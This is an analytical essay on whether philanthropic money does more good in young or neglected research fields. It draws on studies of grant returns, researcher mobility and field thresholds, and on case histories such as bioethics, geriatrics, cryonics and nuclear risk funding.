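Some old fields still produce major discoveries. *Below the Surface* (2026) accepts the evidence that science has slowed, and allows that some fields may be mature, with only more precise measurements left to make. But it lists mathematics and astronomy, both thousands of years old, among the fields with recent fundamental advances. Progress can also be slow for reasons unrelated to a field's age. *Pushing the complexity barrier* (2012) found that progress in two large scientific efforts, one of them weather forecasting, grew far more slowly than the resources invested. Forecasting may improve slowly because the weather is chaotic.

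The amount of work already done and the nature of the problem explain falling returns better than age does. Age may still have some separate effect, because no study has followed many fields from their founding while measuring age, spending and useful results separately. But a funder who knows how much useful work a field has done probably learns little more from its founding date.

### Grants to single laboratories

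Studies of grant size do measure money, but *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* points out that they are about individual scientists, and that the best ways to grow a new field "remain unclear". A scientist has limited time to use additional grants, whatever the age of the field, but a funder can often avoid this limit by paying for another laboratory.

The best-known example comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where Michael Lauer and colleagues compared research support with citation-weighted output for 71,493 investigators. In 2017 the NIH used their results to propose limiting each investigator to the equivalent of three major grants, but withdrew the plan about a month later after protests. The biologist Carl Bergstrom criticised the analysis on Calling Bullshit, a website about misleading uses of data, because Lauer had plotted both variables on logarithmic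 scales and taken the flattening curve as proof of diminishing returns. On such a plot, a curve can flatten while output still grows faster than funding. If the slope falls from 4 to 2, for example, 1 per cent more funding still comes with about 2 per cent more output.

Bergstrom's other, more serious objection, in Calling Bullshit's *The Rule of 21, Part 2*, is that the curve compares different scientists and doesn't show how one scientist's output would change with more money. If review panels are at all good at picking scientists, abler ones get more money. Giving two more grants to a scientist who has one would therefore not raise her output to the average of those who already have three. Taking a grant from a highly productive laboratory could reduce total output even where the curve looks flat.

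Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues (2016), in *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*, studied 12,720 researchers in Québec. Those with twice as much funding published about 19 per cent more articles in health research and 25 per cent more in natural sciences and engineering. Output rose by a smaller percentage than funding, which implies diminishing returns, so Bergstrom's point about logarithmic plots doesn't apply. His point about ability still does, and Mongeon and colleagues say they can't infer a causal mechanism. Outliers also had a large influence. Without them, scientists and engineers with twice the funding had about 2.3 times as many highly cited papers, which would be increasing returns.

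Mairesse, Pezzoni and colleagues (2018), in *Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science*, controlled for differences in ability by comparing each scientist's output in different years, using 240 scientists at a selective American university. In their preliminary results, doubling a scientist's funding led to about 26 per cent more publications, in journals with a slightly lower average impact. Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2019), in *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?*, reviewed 92 papers and found that most empirical studies report flat or diminishing returns above some grant size. Together, these papers are fairly good evidence that very large grants to one laboratory are wasteful. This matters to the question of a field's maturity mainly when the field is so small that new money can only go to its few existing laboratories.

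### From papers to lower risk

A funder who wants to prevent nuclear war or pandemics cares about papers only if they make a catastrophe less likely, and the number of papers can be a poor measure of that. A hundred papers on detecting new pathogens may achieve nothing until a health ministry buys the equipment, and one reliable way to verify that a country has dismantled its warheads might be worth more than all the papers that led up to it.

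The medical data collected by Bloom and colleagues come closest to measuring reduced risk, because they count years of life saved. Bloom and colleagues use publications and clinical trials to measure research effort, whereas most other studies treat publications as the result. Each clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but with just over one by 2006. Before this decline, productivity had risen substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s. Bloom and colleagues suggest that, at least in some areas, ideas may become easier to find at first and harder later.

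An increase in results would not by itself show that returns rose early on. *Quantifying the Ease of Scientific Discovery* (2009) found that ease of discovery declined exponentially in three areas, while the total number of discoveries followed an S-shaped curve. Discoveries can come faster for a while even as each one gets harder, because more people are looking. The cancer figures allow for growing effort, so they are better evidence of an early rise in returns. But they are based on the assumption that research caused all of the improvement in five-year survival. Five-year survival can also rise because doctors diagnose cancer earlier, even if patients die no later.

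No such figures exist for catastrophes that have never happened, so a funder has to assume some relation between research and risk. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of a field's total research halves the chance of a disaster, so the first doubling reduces it from 8 to 4 per cent and the second from 4 to 2 per cent. The number of halvings grows logarithmically with total research, but the second doubling costs twice as much as the first and removes half as much risk. In a field 100 times larger, a dollar would therefore remove 1/10,000 as much risk, instead of the 1/100 that the logarithmic law implies. Other protections can have increasing returns. If terrorists can buy a dangerous material from any supplier that doesn't check its customers, persuading the first nine of ten suppliers to check may reduce the risk very little, and persuading the tenth may remove most of it.

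## When does a dollar do less in a young field?

An additional dollar can do little in a young field because the field is too small for any work to produce results, there is nobody to hire, capable people have already judged the problem hopeless, or early mistakes do lasting damage. Writers on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site about how to do the most good, have used several of these objections to argue that neglectedness is a bad guide to giving. Some of these objections apply only to small or hasty donors.

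### Work that pays only past a threshold

Early money in a field often goes on things that do no good by themselves, so the first dollars may not be the most valuable, as they would be under logarithmic returns. saulius (2020), in *A cause can be too neglected*, gives examples from animal welfare that almost nobody worked on, such as the treatment of baitfish and of rodents fed to pet snakes. saulius first counted this neglect as an advantage and later also as a disadvantage, because a new group has to build its knowledge from scratch and everyone it hires is a beginner. For similar reasons saulius, in *saulius's Quick takes*, thinks that the welfare of wild animals is too neglected for work on it to have a huge impact right away. Advocates for wild animals still have to find out which intermediate goals help, while advocates for farmed animals already know theirs, such as persuading people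 to eat fewer animal products.

Feng, another contributor to the forum, adds that a technical standard or a social norm becomes more useful as more people adopt it, and that organisations improve with practice. Feng thinks returns are S-shaped in most real cases, so the value of a dollar is low at first, rises, and then falls.

A simple formula shows how such a curve affects the ranking of fields. Let x be a field's spending as a multiple of the amount that produces half the possible benefit, and let the benefit be B = x²/(1 + x²). The value of the next dollar is proportional to the slope, 2x/(1 + x²)². The three fields in the table are invented and differ only in their funding.

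| Field | Spending (x) | Benefit so far | Slope | Extra benefit from a gift of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Growing | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Old | 2 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

A small donation does the most in the growing field and the least in the young field, even though the young field has only a fortieth of the old field's money.

A large funder should consider the effect of the whole gift instead of the first dollar. A gift of 0.95 takes the young field to the halfway point and does five times as much good there as in the old field. A gift only slightly larger than the young field's existing spending is enough to do more good there than in the old field. To do more good than in the growing field, the gift has to be about fifteen times the young field's spending. If x measures yearly spending, the funder also has to keep paying or find others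 who will, because a field that falls back below the threshold loses most of the benefit.

Small donors have fewer options. They can pledge money on condition that others give enough to get the field past its threshold. Feng also points out that a gift to a neglected area may attract other donors, which is less likely in an area that already has many. If neither happens, the objection holds and the small donor should give elsewhere.

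All this assumes that people know where the threshold is. If they have no idea, expected returns are roughly logarithmic again, as they were for fusion. Similarly, if a campaigner knows that a bill is forty votes short, persuading one more legislator achieves nothing, but if the count is uncertain, each vote has some chance of deciding the outcome. Thresholds therefore weaken the case for funding young fields most when people know the threshold is far away.

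A field that depends on donors can stay below a threshold for years, even when more funding would bring increasing returns. To grow, a charity has to convince donors that its next million will do more good than its last, which is hard to prove. In a competitive market, by contrast, a firm whose costs fall as it grows will expand and undercut its rivals until the savings run out.

Direct evidence of thresholds comes mostly from studies of single research groups. Kenna and Berche (2010), in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, concluded that interactions between members matter more to a group's quality than the members' average ability. According to a follow-up, *Statistics of statisticians* (2011), quality rises steadily with group size up to a breakpoint, the upper critical mass, and more slowly after that. Below the breakpoint, each newcomer therefore adds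 more to the group's total output than the previous one. Groups below a second, lower critical mass must grow to survive.

But *Academic research groups* (2015) acknowledges that several analyses of citations found no sign of a critical mass, and that some small groups do at least as well as large ones. Good groups may also grow because they are good. *Are there scale economies in scientific production?* (2014) used survey data on German research groups in three fields, and found increasing returns at some sizes and at least constant returns at the others. These studies make it plausible that a lone researcher is less productive than a member of a team. If that is the only threshold, a foundation can cross it with one grant for a few salaries. The studies don't cover thresholds for a whole field. *A formalization of negelectness and it’s implications* suggests one such threshold, a number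 of researchers at which universities may become more likely to teach a subject.

Feng's main example of a whole field is solar power. Investment in renewable energy, most of it solar, reached a record $386 billion in the first half of 2025, yet solar panels supply only about 7 per cent of the world's electricity. Feng argues that further investment still lowers costs and speeds adoption. Feng may be right, but an S-shaped rise in adoption over time doesn't show that each dollar did more than the one before, because investment was rising too.

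### Money that arrives faster than people

A funder with enough money to cross a threshold still needs researchers to hire. Most research spending goes to salaries, and Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, argues that the number of scientists responds little to demand. Much of any increase in US government research spending therefore raises the pay of scientists who are already working. Goolsbee found this especially among physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work is related to defence. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* reports no such rises for civil and chemical engineers, whose work had little to do with defence.

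Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research funding achieves may be 30 to 50 per cent too high, which would mean that between a quarter and a third of the research credited to the funding never happened. By raising researchers' pay, funding also makes research more expensive for firms that receive no government money, so they do less of it.

None of these fields was young. When a very small field hires from larger neighbouring fields, the main difficulty is getting people to move rather than rising wages. Ten new posts in the governance of space settlement, for example, would hardly change what lawyers earn.

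The economist Kyle Myers estimated how much money it takes to get scientists to change topics. He used data from the NIH, which sometimes set aside $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children, and invited proposals. In *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), he looked at which of these competitions scientists entered and how close the topics were to their earlier work. He estimates that a scientist would need to expect about $4 million to change direction by 30 per cent, a shift common in his data. This is far more than the NIH awards through any of its common types of grant. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that the size of the award had much less influence on who applied than the topic's similarity to their past work.

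Myers also compared winners with applicants whose proposals were equally good but who had a lower chance of winning because of unrelated budget limits. Winners published more, and their work was closer to the chosen topic, but both effects faded after four to five years. A funder who wants to move scientists into a new field permanently may therefore have to support them for much longer than one grant lasts.

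These were established biomedical scientists, many of whom would have had a laboratory to reorganise. Philosophers and doctoral students should be much cheaper to move. The cost of moving scientists may also be worth paying, because *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020) found signs that targeted grants attract more productive scientists.

*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that applicants to doctoral programmes are less likely to be admitted if they come from another discipline. A recommendation from somebody who publishes in the new discipline seems to remove about three quarters of this penalty. Young fields have few people who can write such letters, so each established researcher who joins makes it easier for students to follow. But the students who did switch were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work, so admissions committees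 may have been right to favour applicants from their own discipline.

A shortage of mentors limits how fast a field can spend money on newcomers, but it may not limit the total it can spend. Suppose a hypothetical field has ten people who can train others. Each takes one trainee at a time, at a cost of $100,000 a year, and after two years the trainee can start training others. If the field receives a $30 million grant, it can spend only $1 million on trainees in the first year. But the number of mentors doubles every two years, so the field can spend the whole grant in eight years and will then have 160 mentors.

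The example leaves out who will employ those 160 people when the grant ends. American medical research ran into this problem after Congress raised the NIH budget from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. The increase was 66 per cent after adjusting for rising research costs, according to *Be Careful What You Wish For*, in Issues in Science and Technology. The government then essentially froze the budget, and by 2007 rising costs had reduced its real value by 10.9 per cent.

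*What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) found that the number of postdocs, who do research on temporary contracts after their doctorates, grew rapidly during the doubling, while the number of scientists running laboratories barely changed. When funding stopped growing, more people were competing for fewer grants. Between 2003 and 2006, the success rate for the main type of grant fell from 20.5 to 14.7 per cent among first-time applicants, and from 35.1 to 23.6 per cent among those who had held one before.

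It is hard to tell what the extra money achieved. The number of biomedical papers from American laboratories kept growing, but not noticeably faster than before, and the biological and medical sciences' share of the country's scientific articles did not rise. Freeman and Van Reenen acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without the doubling, and that the papers may have improved. They still suspect that a slower increase would have produced more research, because expanding twice as fast causes more than twice the disruption. For example, if disruption grew with the square of the number of laboratories opened in a year, opening 100 in one year would cause ten times as much disruption as opening ten a year for ten years.

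Medical research was a mature field, so its troubles came from how fast its funding grew and how suddenly the growth stopped. Much less money can cause the same troubles in a young field, where $5 million may be several times the annual budget. The objection is strong against large, sudden grants to such a field, but weak against gradual, long-term ones. Private funders also face the choice in Romer's (2001) *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, between paying for more research and paying for more researchers. Where people are scarcer than money, as Feng suggests they may be in AI safety, it makes sense to pay for more researchers first.

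### Problems that capable people have avoided

The argument for logarithmic returns relies partly on researchers choosing the best questions within their field. If they do, they might also choose their field well, in which case a field with few people in it is probably a bad one.

Suppose two fields look equally important and tractable, but one receives $1 million a year and the other $10 million. If returns are logarithmic, the next dollar does ten times as much good in the smaller field. But perhaps well-informed funders have already spread their money so that the next dollar does equal good in both. A funder who thinks the two cases equally likely should expect the dollar to do 5.5 times as much good in the smaller field. A funder who is 90 per cent sure that the others were well informed should still expect it to do 1.9 times as much. The advantage disappears only if the dollar might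 do less good in the smaller field than in the larger one, for instance if there is a 90 per cent chance that it achieves nothing there and a 10 per cent chance that it does ten times as much.

Selection is a bigger problem for a funder who searches for neglected causes. Someone who estimates the value of a hundred causes and picks the highest will probably pick one they have overestimated. This optimiser's curse is worse when the estimates are more uncertain, which is one reason saulius gives for being less excited about work on wild animals. A field that receives no money may also be much worse than one that receives a little, because well-informed funders even out returns only among the fields they support, and a field they reject gets nothing no matter how low its returns are.

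Myers's results are a good reply to this objection. If moving between subjects is as expensive as they suggest, the number of people in a field depends heavily on where they happened to train, and is weak evidence of what they think of its prospects. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) studied machine learning while deep learning was transforming it, and found that for most researchers, 25 to 50 per cent of their work overlapped with what they had done before. Output per author in this group was below the field's average. Some of them may have wanted to move further but lacked the time to retrain or felt unable to risk their careers. So researchers who choose well between questions within a field may still choose badly between fields.

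A field's age can help a funder tell whether others rejected it or overlooked it. Few people have had time to reject a problem that arose last year, but if a problem has been well known for fifty years and still receives little money, capable people are more likely to have looked at it and left. The selection objection (that a field is small because capable people rejected it) is therefore weaker against young fields than against old ones that have stayed small. Where it does apply, a funder can test it by asking the people who left why they did.

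### Early mistakes that last

Early funders can harm a field by setting it on a bad course or damaging its reputation, as people often say happened to cryonics and nanotechnology. Ord's point about course setting applies to bad courses as well as good ones, so the harm from a bad early agenda can exceed the value of the grant that paid for it.

If a better and a worse agenda are equally likely, these effects cancel out on average, and the objection gives no reason to stay away. But funders who know little about the subject do have a reason to stay away, especially if a better-informed funder would otherwise have come first. A careful funder who expects a careless one to arrive next year has a reason to hurry. The harm also depends on the type of spending. When a fellowship fails, a few people lose a year of their careers, but a public campaign based on a mistake can make serious researchers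 avoid the subject for much longer. The risk of lasting harm is therefore mainly a reason to spend early money carefully and to postpone anything that would be hard to undo.

### Is neglectedness still worth measuring?

Some critics on the forum would give up neglectedness as a criterion altogether, partly because total spending is a crude measure of how much useful work others have done. For example, some climate activists campaign for nuclear power and others campaign against it. Adding up their budgets makes the cause look crowded, even if their efforts cancel out. A large field may also spend most of its money badly and leave its best opportunities untouched. Both points are correct, so a funder should look at what a field's money pays for before dismissing the field as crowded.

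Critics also argue that a funder learns more from even a brief investigation of a field's opportunities than from the field's budget. They are probably right about this too, but nobody can investigate every field, and a small budget is an easily checked sign that a field might be worth investigating.

The critics have not shown that a large budget is a good sign. Feng denies arguing that well-funded areas are better, and increasing returns have to end somewhere, if only because the chance of a disaster cannot fall below zero. The strongest objections are about thresholds and staff, and a funder can check both before giving by asking how much money a viable team would need and who would be on it. If the answers are satisfactory and two fields otherwise look equally promising, the one with less money is still the better bet.

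## What has early money achieved in new fields?

Foundations have often put money into fields that barely existed, and what happened afterwards is evidence of how much good early money does. Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, examined eight fields and movements for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. (The same grantmaker has commissioned histories of other causes, including nuclear non-proliferation, which Coefficient Giving's *History of Philanthropy* lists.)

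Muehlhauser found candidate cases by reading earlier work on the history of philanthropy and an almanac of American giving, and by asking colleagues. He favoured cases with helpful written histories and cases that resembled research on the risks of advanced AI as it stood in mid-2016, before most of its growth. He read or skimmed more than 50 book-length histories, but bioethics is the only case he studied fairly thoroughly. For example, he wanted to spend less than ten hours on the conservative legal movement. He warns that his impressions of the cases he covered quickly are the most likely to be mistaken.

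His main conclusion is that the obvious ways of building an academic field often work. These include paying for workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centres.

### Bioethics

For many decades Americans left medical ethics to doctors. In the 1960s, new treatments such as heart transplants, and scandals over research on human subjects, raised difficult moral questions. Most of the medical profession did not want to spend time on these questions, so theologians and philosophers began to work on them full-time.

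In 1969 the philosopher Daniel Callahan and the psychiatrist Willard Gaylin founded the Hastings Center, the first major institute for bioethics. Its first office was on the second floor of Callahan's house. Callahan recalled in an essay for The Hastings Center that neither founder had ever run an organisation or raised money. Most of the early funds came from John D. Rockefeller III, one other private donor, the Rockefeller Foundation and the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency. The centre used the money to hire researchers, hold workshops, invite visiting scholars and start what soon became the field's leading journal.

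In 1971 the Kennedy Foundation gave $1.35 million to set up the Kennedy Institute of Ethics at Georgetown University. Within three years the institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. Its early staff wrote two of the most influential works in the field, the *Belmont Report* on research with human subjects and the textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. The foundation also paid for programmes in medical ethics at Harvard and the University of Wisconsin. Muehlhauser estimates that early funders of bioethics spent $10–20 million in total from the late 1960s through the 1970s.

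In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, and 15 taught no medical ethics at all. By 1984, 84 per cent of schools required a course. Publishers had produced no textbooks while there was no market for them, so teachers of the new courses used the one bioethicists had written. Generations of doctors then learned to discuss ethics in the bioethicists' terms.

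Hospitals changed even faster. A 1983 survey of more than 400 hospitals with over 200 beds found that only 4.3 per cent had an ethics committee. Two years later the figure was 60 per cent, though it may not cover the same kinds of hospital.

Foundations don't deserve all the credit for this. Most of the few committees that existed in 1983 dated from around 1977, the year after a court ruled on whether doctors could withdraw life support from Karen Quinlan, a young woman in a coma. A presidential commission then encouraged hospitals to set up committees and published a model law for them, which probably explains much of the sudden rise. *Evidence-based bioethics* also emphasises court cases and the requirements of the body that accredits American hospitals. That body's standard dates only from 1988, so it can explain why nearly every hospital now has a committee, but not the rise by 1985.

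Scandal was important too. According to *What's the Use?*, a prominent medical article on research ethics in 1966 prompted no immediate action, and the House of Representatives did not respond to Senate hearings in the late 1960s. The government created its first bioethics commission only after the public learned of the Tuskegee study, in which researchers had left black men with syphilis untreated for decades. But when that news broke in 1972, the Hastings Center had already existed for three years and the Kennedy Institute for one. The scandal created demand for ethics experts, some of whom the foundations had already funded.

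Europe's experience suggests what might have happened without them. *50 years of the first ethics commission in Germany* reports that research ethics committees spread through Swedish medical faculties in the 1960s and were widespread in Britain by the early 1970s. Yet *The Emergence and Development of Bioethics in the UK* traces the growth of British bioethics only from the 1980s. The United States would therefore probably have had ethics committees anyway, but doctors might have kept control of bioethics.

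The historian Robert Baker, whom Muehlhauser quotes, attributes the difference mainly to the medical profession. From 1903 through the 1970s, the American Medical Association left ethical judgements to each doctor's conscience, so courts and officials had to look elsewhere for advice. In the Netherlands, the medical association negotiated the rules on euthanasia with the legal authorities and did not involve bioethicists in any major decision. If Baker is right, the American funders achieved so much partly because the medical profession was not providing this advice itself.

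My rough guess is that without the early funders, American bioethics would have developed ten years later, at about the same time as in Britain. If that is right, they paid $1–2 million for each year they brought it forward. This probably understates what they achieved, because the commissions and medical schools of the 1970s would not have waited for bioethicists. Other people would have written the rules and textbooks, and might still be influential today.

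Muehlhauser notes that people still debate whether this influence was good. Bioethicists of the time were more cautious than doctors about new treatments. The founders also did not get quite the field they wanted. Schütz (2023), in *Strategic Ambiguity*, describes how Callahan hoped that bioethicists would ask what the new biology meant for society, but saw them concentrate on clinical questions such as consent forms. In 1974, the Hastings Center closed its journal for longer and more reflective work after two volumes. Callahan later said that it had been harder to get money for the broader questions, or to keep people interested in them. Early money may well have affected the direction of bioethics, as we would expect from the argument for course setting, but the founders had limited control over it.

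### The conservative legal movement and geriatrics

Early money bought much less when American conservatives tried to compete with liberal lawyers. Muehlhauser relies mainly on a history by Steven Teles, who describes how conservative donors spent millions of dollars on public-interest law firms that won few important cases. Each firm covered a region instead of an issue and depended on local businesses, which tended to abandon their free-market principles whenever government intervention suited them.

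In 1980 Michael Horowitz wrote a report for the Scaife Foundation that criticised almost everything conservatives had built in the law. He urged donors to organise by issue, work near Washington, rely less on business and compete for ideas and people at the universities. Several foundations took his advice and had redirected their money by the 1990s. Some went to the Federalist Society, a network of conservative law students and lawyers that both liberals and conservatives consider highly influential. Some went to new law firms, which brought important cases before the Supreme Court and won some.

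The later money achieved far more than the earlier money, although the movement was older by then. Donors learned useful lessons from the first law firms only because Horowitz wrote down what had gone wrong and they were willing to listen. A new field would not get this benefit from its mistakes if its funders never reviewed them.

Law and economics, the branch of the movement that uses economic reasoning to analyse legal rules, did well from early on. It began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s. Douglas Baird, who later became dean of the law school there, remembered "just an open field begging for people to do great work". A major law review would sometimes accept his articles within four days of his having the idea. His experience is an example of easy discoveries in a field with little previous work, although the field was already decades old. Discoveries were probably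 still easy because few lawyers knew any economics.

The legal scholar Henry Manne raised money and organised economics courses for law professors and judges. By 1990, 40 per cent of federal judges had attended one. He also helped 33 economics students to take law degrees, and 16 of them became academics.

From the early 1980s, the John M. Olin Foundation paid for law and economics programmes at leading law schools. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had them, other schools did not want to be left behind, and eight more opened programmes or centres between 1986 and 1989. Olin and other conservative foundations gave the field at least $4.45 million from 1985 to 1989. If each school that joined made the next one easier to persuade, these grants had increasing returns even though the field was about forty years old. A threshold can therefore matter long after a field's first years, and a donor who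 helps the field cross it may do more good than the first donor did.

When the John A. Hartford Foundation began funding American geriatrics, the medical care of old people, the field also already had journals, textbooks and professional societies. But in the early 1980s it was still small for a country with an ageing baby-boom generation. The foundation withdrew from most other areas and paid for research centres, fellowships and the training of doctors, nurses and social workers. It also helped get questions about geriatrics into licensing exams, which gave medical schools a reason to teach the subject. By 2012 it had made 560 grants worth $451 million.

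Muehlhauser has little doubt that geriatrics would have grown much more slowly without the Hartford Foundation. But some of its grants had disappointing results, and he finds it hard to judge how efficient the spending was.

Hartford spent about $15 million a year on geriatrics, roughly what bioethics received in its first decade (without adjusting for inflation). Geriatrics cost more partly because bioethicists could write one textbook for all medical schools, whereas each doctor who treats old people needs separate training. Training the next doctor costs about as much as training the last, as with Cotton-Barratt's laptops, so a large existing budget is a weaker reason not to fund a field like geriatrics.

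### Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology

Donors have also sustained two fields for decades, but neither has grown much. Cryonics preserves people at very low temperatures after medicine can do no more for them, in the hope that future doctors will revive them. Companies preserved only about 250 people in the half century after the practice began in the 1960s. Molecular nanotechnology is Eric Drexler's proposal for tiny machines that would build objects by placing atoms precisely. It has had a few committed advocates since the mid-1980s, but little funding or scientific attention.

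Advocates of cryonics and nanotechnology appealed to the general public before they had done much technical work, and they were dismissive of the scientists closest to their subject. The scientists resented the publicity, and some wrongly suspected that it had brought in a lot of money. According to one cryonicist's history, specialists in low-temperature biology changed the rules of their professional societies to keep cryonicists out and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. When the US government created a large national nanotechnology programme, it mostly excluded Drexler and favoured more feasible work in chemistry and materials science.

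Muehlhauser is very uncertain whether these quarrels held either field back. Perhaps scientists stayed away simply because they thought the ideas would not work. The quarrels can't be the whole explanation, since two other fields flourished despite quarrels of their own. Bioethicists annoyed many doctors, and the pioneers of law and economics told family lawyers that everything they said was wrong. But members of both fields had produced scholarly work that opponents had to answer, and they could find students and patrons elsewhere. Cryonicists needed the scientists they had offended, because nobody else had the skills to improve the method. Funders of a new field would be sensible to pay for technical work before publicity, particularly when most of its future researchers will have to come from one neighbouring discipline.

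### How long do new fields need support?

Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment, in a project linked to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, studied ten academic fields that aim to develop a technology. They call a field self-sustaining once it can attract the money and expertise it needs without depending on a particular small group of people or funders. They judged that eight of the ten had reached this point. The table, taken from their *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining*, gives the dates they chose and the events they based them on.

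| Field | Self-sustaining from | Main sign |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion power | 1955 | Several countries admitted that they had fusion programmes |
| AI | 1956 | The Dartmouth workshop brought researchers together |
| Solid-state batteries | 1992 | Scientists made the first fully solid lithium batteries |
| Quantum computing | 1996 | The US government announced its interest |
| Genetic circuits | 2000 | *Nature* published the first two working examples |
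| DNA nanotechnology | 2001 | Several research groups were active and government money was arriving |
| RNA vaccines | 2005 | Scientists found a way to avoid extreme inflammation |
| Clean meat (grown from cells) | 2013 | Researchers presented a prototype burger in public |

These eight fields took a median of 18 years to become self-sustaining, counting from the first deliberate work on the technology. The individual times were 5 (genetic circuits), 16, 16, 17, 19, 26, 26 and 63 years (clean meat). The other two fields had existed for 31 and 40 years without becoming self-sustaining. They were atomically precise manufacturing, a later name for Drexler's idea, and a programme to reverse ageing by repairing the damage it does.

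Leaving out the two unfinished fields makes the process look quicker than it is. Snodin and Kinniment therefore also used a Kaplan–Meier estimate, a method from medical statistics that accounts for cases still unfinished when a study ends, and got a mean of 31 years. Even this may be too low, because the calculation in effect assumes that both unfinished fields will succeed by their 63rd year, the longest time in the data. The dates are also rough, since Snodin and Kinniment are not experts in these technologies and usually spent only 10 to 20 hours collecting data on each one. They also tended to choose ambitious technologies, which may take longer than most. Still, a new field probably won't be able to support itself after one five-year grant.

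The study also recorded which of 29 conditions held in each year. One was funding of roughly $2 million a year or more, in today's money, from sources that accepted a high risk of failure. All eight successful fields had such funding before they became self-sustaining, some for more than a decade. At $2 million a year, 18 years of support would cost $36 million. But both unfinished fields had also received such funding for at least ten years, so it was not sufficient. It may not be a separate cause of success, since a field can hardly count as self-sustaining without funding. The money also usually came from governments, so these cases are weak evidence of what a private donor could achieve alone.

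Unlike the others, the two unfinished fields had no early prototype and faced opposition from mainstream scientists. This fits Muehlhauser's suspicion about quarrels, but it adds less support than it seems to, because one of the two fields is nanotechnology, which he also studied. The scientists may also have objected because there was no prototype.

Many fields had to wait for advances elsewhere. People first worked on clean meat around 1950, for example, but needed decades of progress in growing tissue for medicine. Krauss (2025), in *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods*, traces the origins of more than 350 fields and emphasises the methods and tools that made them possible. If he is right, funding a field before its key tool exists may achieve little, and the same money might do more if spent on developing the tool.

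Small amounts of early support can be very valuable if they keep the right people at work until conditions improve. The chemist Ned Seeman developed DNA nanotechnology largely on his own for about 20 years, until the tools were good enough to attract other groups. In the mid-1990s, most people thought RNA treatments were a dead end because they had killed laboratory animals. Two scientists spent around a decade solving the problem. If they had given up, a new grant to an established field of medicine would probably not have replaced their work.

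### Fields without histories

The largest problem with all this evidence is that it mostly leaves out fields that received money and then disappeared. Muehlhauser looked for fields with good written histories, and historians have little reason to write about a field that soon dissolved. Snodin and Kinniment say they found it hard to identify fields that made some progress but never became self-sustaining. Cryonics and nanotechnology only partly fill this gap, because both still have advocates who tell their story.

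Survivorship bias can make useless grants look successful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fifth of new fields flourish whether or not foundations fund them, and that historians write about every field that flourishes but only one in twenty of those that fail. Out of 100 funded fields, they write about the 20 that flourished and 4 that failed. A reader would conclude that early funding works five times out of six, although it made no difference.

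Funders also choose fields that look likely to grow. Hirschhorn and Gilmore (2004), in *Ideas in Philanthropic Field Building*, advise foundation staff to look for practices in which many people already invest their own time and money, and to avoid ideas that are in decline. This is reasonable advice, but if foundations follow it, the fields they fund will do better than others even when the grants have no effect.

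Some movements have grown quickly without much money from large donors. Between 1965 and 1970, the share of Americans who named air and water pollution as a problem that needed more government attention rose from 17 to 53 per cent. Major philanthropists seem to have helped with very few of the roughly 12,000 local events on the first Earth Day in 1970. But the environmental movement does not clearly show how a movement grows without early funding, because foundations gave start-up money to nearly every environmental organisation founded in those years.

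A better study would use old lists of grants to compare every new field that a group of foundations supported in the 1970s, including the forgotten ones, with similar fields that the foundations turned down. Until someone does this, bioethics shows that $10–20 million can help to transform a profession, but not how often such efforts succeed. If the typical attempt cost $15 million and one in twenty worked as well as bioethics did, each success would cost $300 million, which might still be a bargain. If only one in a thousand did, each success would cost $15 billion.

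## What does nuclear risk show about funding an old field?

Foundations have built institutions to work on nuclear risk, supported them for decades and, in several cases, left the field. Its history therefore shows what money can do in an old field and what happens when some of that money stops.

### From the scientists' movement to standing institutions

Scientists who had helped build the atomic bomb started the field of nuclear risk. In 1945 they founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and what became the Federation of American Scientists, and they soon lobbied Congress to put atomic energy under civilian control. In 1957 the businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War to meet in the Canadian village of Pugwash. The Pugwash conferences that followed let American and Soviet scientists discuss arms control when their governments were hardly talking.

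The American government paid for much of the field's early theory. In the 1950s Albert Wohlstetter and others at RAND, a research organisation that worked mainly for the US Air Force, showed that a surprise attack could destroy American bombers on their bases. The economist Thomas Schelling, who spent a year at RAND, argued that enemies share an interest in weapons that can survive a first strike, because then neither side has to fire first for fear of losing its weapons. This idea became a foundation of arms control in the 1960s.

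Private money did more for the field's institutions. In the 1970s the Ford Foundation supported centres at Harvard, Stanford and other universities, which trained specialists who moved in and out of government. Ploughshares, a foundation that works only on nuclear weapons, began in 1981 (Ploughshares, *Forty-five years of building a safer world*, 2026). The Carnegie Corporation of New York dates its nuclear grants from 1983, and the MacArthur Foundation set up its programme on peace and security in 1984. These last three funders arrived when the field was almost forty years old.

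The programme to secure Soviet weapons is probably the best example of what foundations' money achieved. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, a Harvard team funded by the Carnegie Corporation studied what might happen to its nuclear arsenal. In November, team members briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, and within weeks Congress allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $400 million on securing and destroying Soviet weapons. The Nunn-Lugar programme later helped Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus give up the warheads on their territory.

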